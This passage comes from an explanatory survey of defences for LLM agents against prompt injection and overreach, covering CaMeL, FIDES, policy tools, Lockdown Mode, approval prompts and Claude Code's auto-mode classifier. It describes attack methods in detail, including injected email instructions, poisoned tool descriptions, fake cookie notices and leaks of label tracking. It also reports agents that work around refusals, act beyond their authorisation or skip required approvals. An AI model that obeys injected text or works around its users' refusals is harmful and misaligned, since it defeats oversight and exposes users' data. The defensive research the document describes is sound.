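Vague requests are a problem for both security and usefulness. Ma and colleagues found that, without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, and at most 63.9% of the time when the request was more specific. Progent kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request, partly because it often allowed only read-only tools for the vague ones. The support agent's task, "answer the new message", is also very vague. If the firm used the customer's email to fill in the details, a stranger would influence the policy that limits the agent's tools.

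#### Newer policy systems

AGENTCAP, from November 2026, also checks where an argument came from. In its sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the agent must first have permission to check the balance. The recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request, and AGENTCAP refuses the payment if the name appears only in untrusted text the agent has read. To let its agent reply to emails, the grinder firm would have to mark the sender's address as trusted and the email's body as untrusted.

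On AgentDojo, AGENTCAP reduced attack success from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, it lowered the share of tasks completed by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. AGENTCAP did better than Progent in the same comparison, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote its policies in advance for each type of work, whereas a model wrote Progent's rules during each task. They have not yet tested AGENTCAP against adaptive attackers.

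Other systems translate a company's written policy into rules. How much this reduces task completion depends heavily on the work. *NOMOS* (2026) reports a drop of 5 percentage points on travel tasks, which was not statistically significant in that test, and 76 points on Slack tasks. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) warns that developers may turn the protection off if its rules are too narrow. Software applies bad rules as consistently as good ones, so *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing rules with independently written scenarios.

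### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that disables or limits some of the product's main features for security. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. It aims to block the last step of data theft, the outgoing request. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing is limited to cached pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. If an agent hides data in a web address, the attacker's server therefore never receives it. Search results may be missing or out of date as a result of this limit.

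OpenAI disabled some features entirely because it could not give strong guarantees for them. These include agent mode and deep research, which carries out longer investigations on the web. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis or display images in ordinary answers. The image restriction closes the route that EchoLeak used.

In Lockdown Mode, personal accounts lose live access to outside services and cannot change anything in them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that connectors can still use data already copied to OpenAI. In company workspaces, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* advises them to let an app write only where everyone who will see the result is someone they trust. If one role permits an action and a Lockdown Mode role restricts it, the restriction applies.

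With these limits, ChatGPT on a personal account couldn't do the support agent's job, because it couldn't send the reply or look up today's courier delays. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting. People with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat, and they will be tempted to when a search returns old results.

OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the setting will prevent data theft. It says risk may remain through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, so a developer who turns it on in ChatGPT still has to restrict Codex separately.

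### An approved tool can change

Suppose the grinder firm reviews and approves a courier-tracking tool. If the tool runs on the firm's own computer, staff can read its code and keep using the same version. A remote tool runs on the supplier's servers, where the supplier or an intruder can change it at any time. Anthropic recommends trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first, though a tool could still change after the trial.

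OpenAI warns that an update can give a read-only connector an action that changes data, and recommends blocking new actions until the person responsible has reviewed them. The harness could enforce this by comparing the current tool list with the approved one. This check would catch a new "delete" action, but not a server that keeps the same list and starts copying every query to a third party.

A tool's description can also carry an attack, because the harness puts it in the prompt before the model calls any tool. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) tested injections in the tool information that MCP servers provide. The injections were designed to leak data through an extra call to a logging tool.

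A legitimate tool can return hostile text even if the tool never changes. In Anthropic's example, a GitHub connector passes malware checks and then loads a project description written by an attacker. Anthropic therefore recommends scanning tool results as carefully as web pages before they reach the model. A small, fast model can do the scanning, though it adds some delay.

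## Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Rules on tools limit what a bad call can do, but the model still chooses its calls after reading untrusted text, such as a stranger's email. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set the stricter aim that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects, even if it completely fools the model. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to meet this aim with current models, so each of their designs gives up some kinds of task.

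### Fixed menus, early plans and separate readers

In the strictest design, the model matches a request to an action on a fixed menu prepared by the developer, such as sending a customer a link to her last order, and ordinary software carries it out. The model never sees the result, so hostile text in a record or on a web page can't affect it. Whoever writes the request can still pick any item, so every item must be safe for a stranger to choose. With a menu, the grinder firm's agent could answer "where is my order?" but not a question about a strange noise, unless the developer had planned for that question.

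In plan-then-execute, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan has one call to read the calendar and one to email the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, though it can rewrite the body of the email. This design rules out tasks in which the next action depends on what the agent finds, such as working through a to-do list. It also protects less when the planned tools are powerful. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, an agent limited to finding and moving files could still move private ones to a public network drive.

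*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant's work between two models. The planner calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while the reader processes that text but has no tools. The reader's answers are stored in named variables, such as SUMMARY. The planner can issue the call "send SUMMARY to John" without reading the summary, and ordinary software inserts the text when the call runs. Because the planner never reads untrusted text, it can't follow an attacker's instructions in that text, but it also can't carry out a legitimate list of jobs in a colleague's email.

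A developer can also limit the form of the reader's answers. To collect a month's invoices, for example, the agent could give each file to a separate reader that answers only yes or no. A malicious file could be mistaken for an invoice but couldn't affect how the agent treats the other files. Yes-or-no answers are enough for sorting and counting but not for writing summaries. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a reader that reduces outside documentation to a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, though the agent loses all the explanations and examples.

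These designs mostly assume that the person making the request is honest. But if a customer asks for a quote and slips in an instruction to give a large discount, the system can turn the request into a database query and delete the original wording before the model writes its answer. The answer then can't reflect details missing from the query.

### CaMeL and the support email

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which combines the two-model split with a record of where every value came from. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison wrote that it was an advance after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution.

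For the instruction "answer the new message", CaMeL's planner might write a program like this (simplified):

```
mail   = read_new_email()
number = reader("Find the order number", mail)
order  = get_order(number)
news   = search_web("delays " + order.courier)
reply  = reader("Write a polite reply", mail, order, news)
send_email(to = mail.sender, body = reply)
```

1. The planner writes the whole program from the firm's instruction and the tool descriptions, before anyone opens the email.
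2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the email in a variable with a tag that records its source.
3. The reader finds the order number. The interpreter tags the number as coming from the email, and the planner never sees it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a successor system, describes as a Python function. The policy for sending email could require that the recipient has the right to see all the private data in the message.

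Suppose the email contains an injected instruction to look up other customers' details. It may fool the reader, but the attack fails however persuasive the text is, because the reader has no tools and the program has no line that searches all customers.

An attacker could instead quote another customer's order number. The reader correctly returns that number, and the program fetches that customer's order and puts it in a reply to the attacker. The fixed program doesn't prevent this leak because the sequence of actions hasn't changed. The policy prevents it because the order's tag shows that only the customer who placed the order may see it.

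A third attack passes both checks. A web page about courier delays could contain hidden text that makes the reader tell the customer to pay a fee through a link. The email goes to the right person and reveals no one else's data, but an honest customer gets a fraudulent message from the firm's own address. A policy against using web text in emails would stop this, but it would also stop the agent from describing the delay. As a compromise, the firm could have the reader answer only whether there is a delay and have the program add a sentence that a person wrote in advance.

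The program also has to handle every kind of email, because the planner can't read the email first. It would need separate branches for deliveries, returns and broken parts, and the reader's answer would decide which one runs. A customer could therefore trigger any branch by writing the right sort of email, so refunds would still need a check against the order record.

### Labels for trust and secrecy in FIDES

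FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner work one step at a time. It attaches two labels to each piece of data. The trust label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and the secrecy label lists who may read it. Anything derived from several sources takes the most restrictive combination of their labels, so one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cho may read one document, and Bob, Cho and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cho may read a summary of both.

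Two basic policies use these labels:

- An action with consequences, such as a refund, may run only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to call the tool or its arguments.
- Data may leave only if everyone who will receive it has the right to read it.

The secrecy policy also catches leaks without an attacker, such as the summary of a restricted complaint posted to a firm-wide channel.

FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does, but its planner can read a variable's contents. Once it does, the planner's context counts as untrusted, and the system blocks any action that requires a trusted decision. After reading an email, the support agent could still reply to the sender if the policy for replies checks only secrecy, but it could no longer issue a refund.

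The planner can also send the reader a question with a limited set of answers, such as whether an email requests a meeting, and receive only the answer. A company may decide to trust a yes or no derived from an untrusted email, since one word is very unlikely to carry an injection. This allows more tasks than hiding the email completely, but the sender still controls whether the answer is yes.

### What the guarantees assume

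Costa and colleagues prove that the tracking can prevent secret data from flowing directly to someone who isn't allowed to see it. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from the agent's choices. If an agent books a specialist only when a test result is positive, anyone who sees the booking learns the result. A rule against such inferences would have to forbid almost every visible action after the agent reads a secret, so Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive.

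CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. They would not have stopped the prompt that an Anthropic employee pasted into Claude Code, because they would have treated it as the user's own request. Their guarantees also don't cover a malicious tool description or a planner that misunderstands the request.

The labels must also be correct. If the firm marks a sender's address as trusted, its mail server must reject forged addresses. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted in their tests if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. That isolates the mechanism for testing, but a company has to label its data without knowing which attacks will come.

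Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *The LLMbda Calculus* that such tracking is easy to get wrong. In one of their examples, a program starts with a public flag set to "rich" and clears it only if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL marks the flag as secret when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the program leaves the flag alone, so it stays public even though it now reveals that the balance is high. They also found a leak in the ordinary code that restarts CaMeL after a failure. Each refusal by the policy reveals one yes-or-no fact about hidden data, and enough retries could reveal all of it.

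An attacker who can't influence the planner would have trouble getting it to write such a program, so these flaws seem less urgent than an ordinary injection. But they show that CaMeL's guarantee depends on the details of its interpreter. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), who include one of CaMeL's designers, accept that their extension of CaMeL inherits the problem with the flag. It avoids the other leak because it doesn't retry.

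Garby and colleagues built their agent, Randori, on an interpreter whose security properties they proved in the proof-checking language Lean. On a set of simulated banking tasks, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. People must still decide what the policies should forbid, because the proof only covers how labels spread.

### How many tasks still get done

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. An ordinary agent let 152 attacks through, while FIDES with its policies on let none through. With the policies off, FIDES let 21 through because its planner could open untrusted variables and carry on as normal. A stricter version that never opened them stopped every attack even without policies, though it completed fewer tasks.

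Averaged over the four areas, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES with policies completed 50%. Costa and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent that worked under the same policies but could not hide untrusted text. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES blocks by design. A stronger model, o1, used the variables better and widened the lead over the basic agent to 16 points.

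CaMeL's results vary more. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test on the same benchmark in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival defence that keeps the usual step-by-step loop, completed 59. The test ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have caused it to fail some tasks. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on banking tasks, so figures for CaMeL without those checks overstate how useful a fully protected version would be.

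Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on newer models. A lead agent delegated parts of each task to specialists, and the tasks dealt with industrial equipment. One was to find which sensors on a chiller could reveal overheating. CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points with the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. Better planners seem to reduce this problem, but they still can't foresee everything.

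The same study leaves it unclear how much CaMeL adds to a current model. Without CaMeL, attacks on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, since participants in the Gray Swan competition broke every model they attacked. That seems right, because the main reason to use CaMeL is to protect against attacks that nobody has written yet.

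*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparison is unfair because, in practice, an ordinary agent often has to ask a person before each consequential action, while an agent with labels has to ask only when an action breaks a policy. With the model o3-mini and no human help, an agent that had to ask every time completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, and FIDES completed 50.1%. The paper's system, Prudentia, completed 59.1% because its planner takes the policies into account and avoids opening untrusted text without good reason.

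When Prudentia needs a person's decision, it can ask whether an email is trustworthy instead of asking about each action, so a to-do list with ten items requires one question rather than ten. But if the person wrongly approves a malicious email, all ten actions may follow. The reply is convincing for companies that would otherwise require approvals, but less so for those that would accept some risk and let the agent act alone.

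### Extra time, tokens and preparation

CaMeL is slow and uses many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task with CaMeL and 6.3 without a defence, because CaMeL calls the model repeatedly to write and correct its program. In a separate test with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. FIDES also adds model calls whenever the planner queries the reader, and Costa and colleagues had not yet optimised it for speed.

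Several newer systems keep the ordinary agent loop and use software to check most actions. ToolFence calls a model for review only when an action doesn't fit the plan for the task. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that compares values such as recipients and web addresses with trusted ones, and calls a model only when its policy doesn't settle whether to allow the action. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes a system for tasks in which the agent has to find the recipient or amount as it works.

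| System | Time per task | Tokens, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 6.3 s → 81.7 s | about 2.8 times |
| ToolFence | 6.3 s → 10.3 s | about the same for the main agent |
| TraceGrant | 22.9 s → 30.2 s | 1.37 times |
| Kairos | – | 1.18 times |

The tests used different models, so only CaMeL's and ToolFence's times can be compared directly. CaMeL's delay would be tolerable for email but not for a phone call.

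Setting up these systems also takes work. CaMeL's planner writes code to handle a tool's output before the tool runs, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact output format to every tool description. They consider this a small, one-time job. Policies probably need more regular attention. In the support program above, the courier's name comes from a private customer record, so a strict secrecy policy would block the web search. Someone at the firm would have to decide that the search may include the courier's name but not the customer's street, and make similar decisions for every other tool.

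### Teams of agents and screens

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents all ran CaMeL. A user asked the lead agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained an injection, and a notification agent was supposed to send the summary.

The lead agent's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the injection in the summary and added a line that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The remedy is to send the instruction and the data separately and make the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output. On the paper's benchmark, this cut the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero and lowered task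 success only slightly further.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program in advance, with branches for everything that might appear. These programs contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

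They also remained open to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many programs include a step that closes cookie notices. An attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement. The reader then reports the fake notice's position, and the program clicks through to the attacker's site. Checking the screenshot against the page's code doesn't reliably help, because the attacker may control some of that code too.

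*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a defence that gives each branch its own list of permitted sites and tools. COBRA could then bar the step that closes a cookie notice from opening a new site. If a decision depends on something that only an untrusted screen can show, COBRA prompts the user before it settles the plan.

### Use outside the laboratory

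In May, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers can now try the labels without building the tracking themselves, but an experimental release is weak evidence that companies rely on them in production.

Simpler versions of these ideas are already common, since most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used structured workflows. The teams may have chosen them mainly for reliability, but a fixed order of steps also limits the actions that hostile text can trigger. It doesn't protect the values passed between steps, so an injection in an insurance claim form could still change what the agent concludes about the patient.

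## Approval by people and by classifiers

Claude Code originally showed an approval prompt before most actions other than reading files. The user sees the proposed command and can allow it, refuse it or click "don't ask again".

To judge an approval request, the user has to know what the command will do on this computer and whether that is part of the task, but the command's text often shows neither. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a routine command whose effect depends on a file in the project. In one project it deletes only the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code and its history, but the user sees the same approval prompt in both cases.

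*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the approval prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files.

An approval prompt for a mail tool is much easier to judge, because a clerk at the grinder firm can read the draft reply and check the address.

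A setting called "Needs approval" does not always produce a prompt. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June. With that setting on, Claude's chat app created an email draft without prompting the user, apparently because a model had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's ordinary chat prompted the user every time, but its agent mode opened Gmail in a remote browser without a prompt.

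### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an approval rate of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in 100 should be refused, a perfectly careful user approves 99%. The rate also leaves out people who no longer see permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. That suggests they read plans more closely, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

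In a more informative experiment from the same report, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not risking their own files, so developers may be more careful on their own machines. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so reducing the number of prompts would solve only part of the problem.

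People outside the software industry refused more often in an experiment with plainly worded prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants approved these 40% of the time. The one they approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would find helpful. Without it, the approval rate was 32%. About a third of participants let the assistant read private messages that it didn't need.

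The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to the wording alone, and Yan's participants risked no real money or data. They spent an average of 142 seconds in total on their decisions, or about 8 seconds per prompt.

Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They picked "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They allowed more overreach than the people who had judged every action, but felt about as much in control.

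### Fewer prompts and more interruptions

In Anthropic's internal use, letting Claude Code work inside a sandbox without asking for approval cut permission prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts would mostly be about actions that reach outside the sandbox. The 84% figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work between user messages.

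Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more skeptical account, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Many interruptions are therefore ordinary steering and provide little evidence of whether users would catch a dangerous action in time.

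In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. More of them (69.2%) said they interrupted or redirected the agent as it worked. These figures are self-reported, and the experiment with testers suggests that 47.7% is too high.

Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with his refusals. A developer who refuses to let an agent read a password file may also want to stop it from getting the password any other way, but the approval prompt usually covers only one command.

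### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August, and according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in it on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. The harness lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review later.
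2. For most other actions, including shell commands, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again and reasons before it decides.
4. If it still decides to block, the harness refuses the action and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can look for a safer way.
5. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the harness turns to a person.

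The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so an injection in a page or file can't reach it directly. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision.

### How often the classifier is wrong

In Anthropic's first tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents used by Anthropic staff. It missed 17% of overeager actions, which were meant to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

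If an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are overeager, the classifier needlessly stops about four of the 990 harmless ones (990 × 0.4%) and misses an average of 1.7 overeager ones (10 × 17%). About eight of its 12 stops are justified. The quick check alone would cause 84 needless stops and miss an average of 0.7 overeager actions. The second look therefore prevents about 80 needless stops but lets through about one more overeager action.

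The share of overeager actions in this example is invented, and the share of needless stops depends heavily on it. If only one action in 1,000 were overeager, about four in five stops would be needless.

When the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as covered by the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

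Most users don't review that carefully, and auto mode compares well with their actual behavior. In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users choose the mode and Anthropic recommends manual review for the riskiest work.

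Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

#### Vague requests

Outside tests have given much worse results. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites one in which auto mode missed up to 81% of unauthorised actions, and 36.8% of all actions never reached the classifier.

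In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested the automatic checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Many of the requests given to the agents were vague. One was to delete old experiment files, without stating whose, although the test's rules allowed the agent to delete only the user's own. The checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that broke such rules.

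Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or the tool results, so no reviewer could have known it. That makes the test seem harsh, but people do leave such rules out of their requests, and an agent that guesses wrong may delete a colleague's work. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and reran the same checks on the same actions.

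| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The extra sentence also changed what the agents tried to do, and none proposed a forbidden action in 384 repeat runs of the full tasks. Using a stronger model in the checker helped far less. It did not improve results for Codex or Qwen Code, and Claude Code's misses fell only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which the harness treats as a block.

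The samples are small, with only 24 forbidden actions for Claude Code, and its checker wrongly approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 in three rounds. Still, developers can easily follow the practical advice by writing "delete only my own files in the test folder" instead of "clean up the old files".

#### Judging the effects of a command

A classifier that reads only the command has the same trouble judging `make clean && make` as a person does. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs the command in a copy that it can roll back. It records which files the command changed, which passwords or keys it read, and what it tried to contact. A model compares this record with the user's request, and Caper then keeps the result or rolls the copy back.

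With Caper, 7.8% of runs ended in harm on a set of tasks with harmful code hidden inside ordinary tools, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. It blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Caper can't take back anything that leaves the sandbox, so it cuts off outgoing network access during the trial run. That works for a build command but not for the support agent, whose main action is to send an email.

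### When to bring in a person

A step limit saves time and lets a person check the agent's work before an early mistake spreads far. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred checking partway through to checking only at the end. But an agent can email out a customer list in one step, so the limit works best where no single step can do much damage.

A developer who reviews the finished work makes fewer decisions, reading one set of changes instead of 50 commands, and can run tests on the result. But a review at the end can't prevent harm the agent does while working, so the agent still needs a sandbox. Developers may also skip the review when time is short. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything."

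A company can also ask for approval only when an action is irreversible. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions on its public interface were irreversible, which would mean eight prompts per 1,000 actions. The estimate relies on Claude's judgment of each action, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. The support agent would need far more prompts because it can't take back a reply once a customer has it.

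Whether an action is irreversible also depends on the setting, since deleting a file does little harm if there is a backup. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether the user can undo the action and how.

For a developer at the grinder firm, the best arrangement is probably a sandbox where actions are approved automatically, followed by a review of the finished change. Each action on a live system should still need approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks every call when a session touches production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

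An office worker needs a fixed limit such as Cowork's VM, plus a few plain-language prompts about money, deletions or messages. The firm's clerk could approve each reply before it goes out. Approving 200 replies a day at 8 seconds each would take her about 27 minutes, but checking each one properly against the order would take longer.

With ordinary prompts, an overnight job that requested approval at ten in the evening would be held up until morning. Auto mode lets the agent try another approach after a refusal, and ends an unattended run once it reaches the refusal limit. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a harmless job would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 actions on average, or sooner if the refusals come in clusters.

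Such a job should leave its results as proposals. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m., it worked until 5 a.m., and he had three pull requests to review in the morning. The grinder firm could similarly have the agent draft replies to its support mail overnight, with no power to send them, for the clerk to check.

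## How speed and security trade against each other

Most protections make an agent wait for a check, a sandbox or a person. The ten-step task from the earlier sections takes 60 seconds without these protections. The table adds one protection at a time. The times for checks and approval are assumed, while the start-up times were reported earlier for a Firecracker microVM and for a container that had to download three Python packages.

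| Protection | Added time | Task time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3-second check on each tool result | 3 s | 63 s |
| New microVM, started once | about 0.1 s | about 60 s |
| New container with packages to download | 17.4 s | 77 s |
| One approval that takes five minutes | 300 s | 360 s |

The wait for a person's approval is 100 times as long as all ten checks together, so a firm that dropped the checks but kept the approval would save less than 1% of the total time. Checks matter more in long tasks, because the time they take grows with the number of steps. They would add a minute to a task with 200 steps.

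### Cheaper checks

An agent system can save time by using a small classifier for most checks and a slower model only for doubtful cases, as Claude Code's auto mode does. At the error rates given earlier, its classifier would flag about 9% of actions. Assuming the classifier takes 0.2 seconds and the slower model takes 3 seconds, checks would average about 0.5 seconds per action, compared with 3 seconds if the slower model checked everything.

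The harness can also run a check while the model is working:

1. A tool result arrives, and the harness sends it to the classifier and the main model at the same moment.
2. The classifier finishes after 0.3 seconds. The model needs 4 seconds to produce its next tool call.
3. The harness runs that call only if the classifier has cleared the result. Otherwise, it discards the call and removes the result from the context.

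If the check takes C seconds and the model takes G seconds, the check adds a wait of max(0, C − G) seconds. In this example the wait is zero, and even a 5-second check would add only 1 second per step.

Letting the model start before a security check finishes is safe only if nothing leaves the harness until the check is done, because the model may already have read hostile text. A streamed reply could show the user a malicious link, or a speculative tool call could send data out. The harness has to hold back both, so streaming and speculation save less time.

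A check on the agent's next action can't start until the model has chosen that action, but it could run at the same time as the action. The action would have to run in a sandbox copy, like those Chen and colleagues use for speculation, and the harness would have to hold back the changes until the check passes. This works only for effects that the copy can contain.

### Sandboxes that save time

A provider can hide start-up time by preparing sandboxes before anyone needs them. If ten tasks arrive each minute and a sandbox takes 17.4 seconds to prepare, the provider must have about three in preparation at any moment, plus spares for busy periods. The spares take up memory while idle. Reusing an old sandbox would take fewer resources, but it might still contain the previous customer's files. It is safer to prepare new ones with only common software and add the customer's files and credentials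 once a task begins.

A strict sandbox can also make the agent faster by reducing approvals. Anthropic reported that its sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%. If a coding task normally produced ten prompts and the developer took 8 seconds over each, that reduction would cut the waiting time from 80 seconds to about 13. Anthropic also provides a container setup that lets Claude Code run unattended. A strict sandbox saves less time when the agent often needs something outside it, because a person may have to approve each exception.

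### What speculative calls reveal

When a speculative tool call turns out to be wrong, the harness can discard the result, but an outside service has already received the request.

*Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. A speculative agent searches for tenant law, which it needs, but also for free apartments, eviction law and personal loan rates. The user sees only an answer about the lease, but the outside services have received the agent's guess that the user may be facing eviction and short of money.

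The usual restriction of guesses to read-only actions doesn't prevent outsiders from learning from them. Li and colleagues use a list of such actions and call their method "lossless", but they mean only that wrong guesses don't change what the agent does.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on 30 hand-written tasks, each with a hidden sensitive topic. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the requests an outside service would receive and had it choose the topic from a list.

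| Treatment of guessed calls | Topic identified |
|---|---|
| No speculation | 44% |
| Send every guess | 97% |
| Send only read-only guesses | 97% |
| Send every guess, clean the record afterwards | 97% |
| Replace sensitive wording before sending | 53% |
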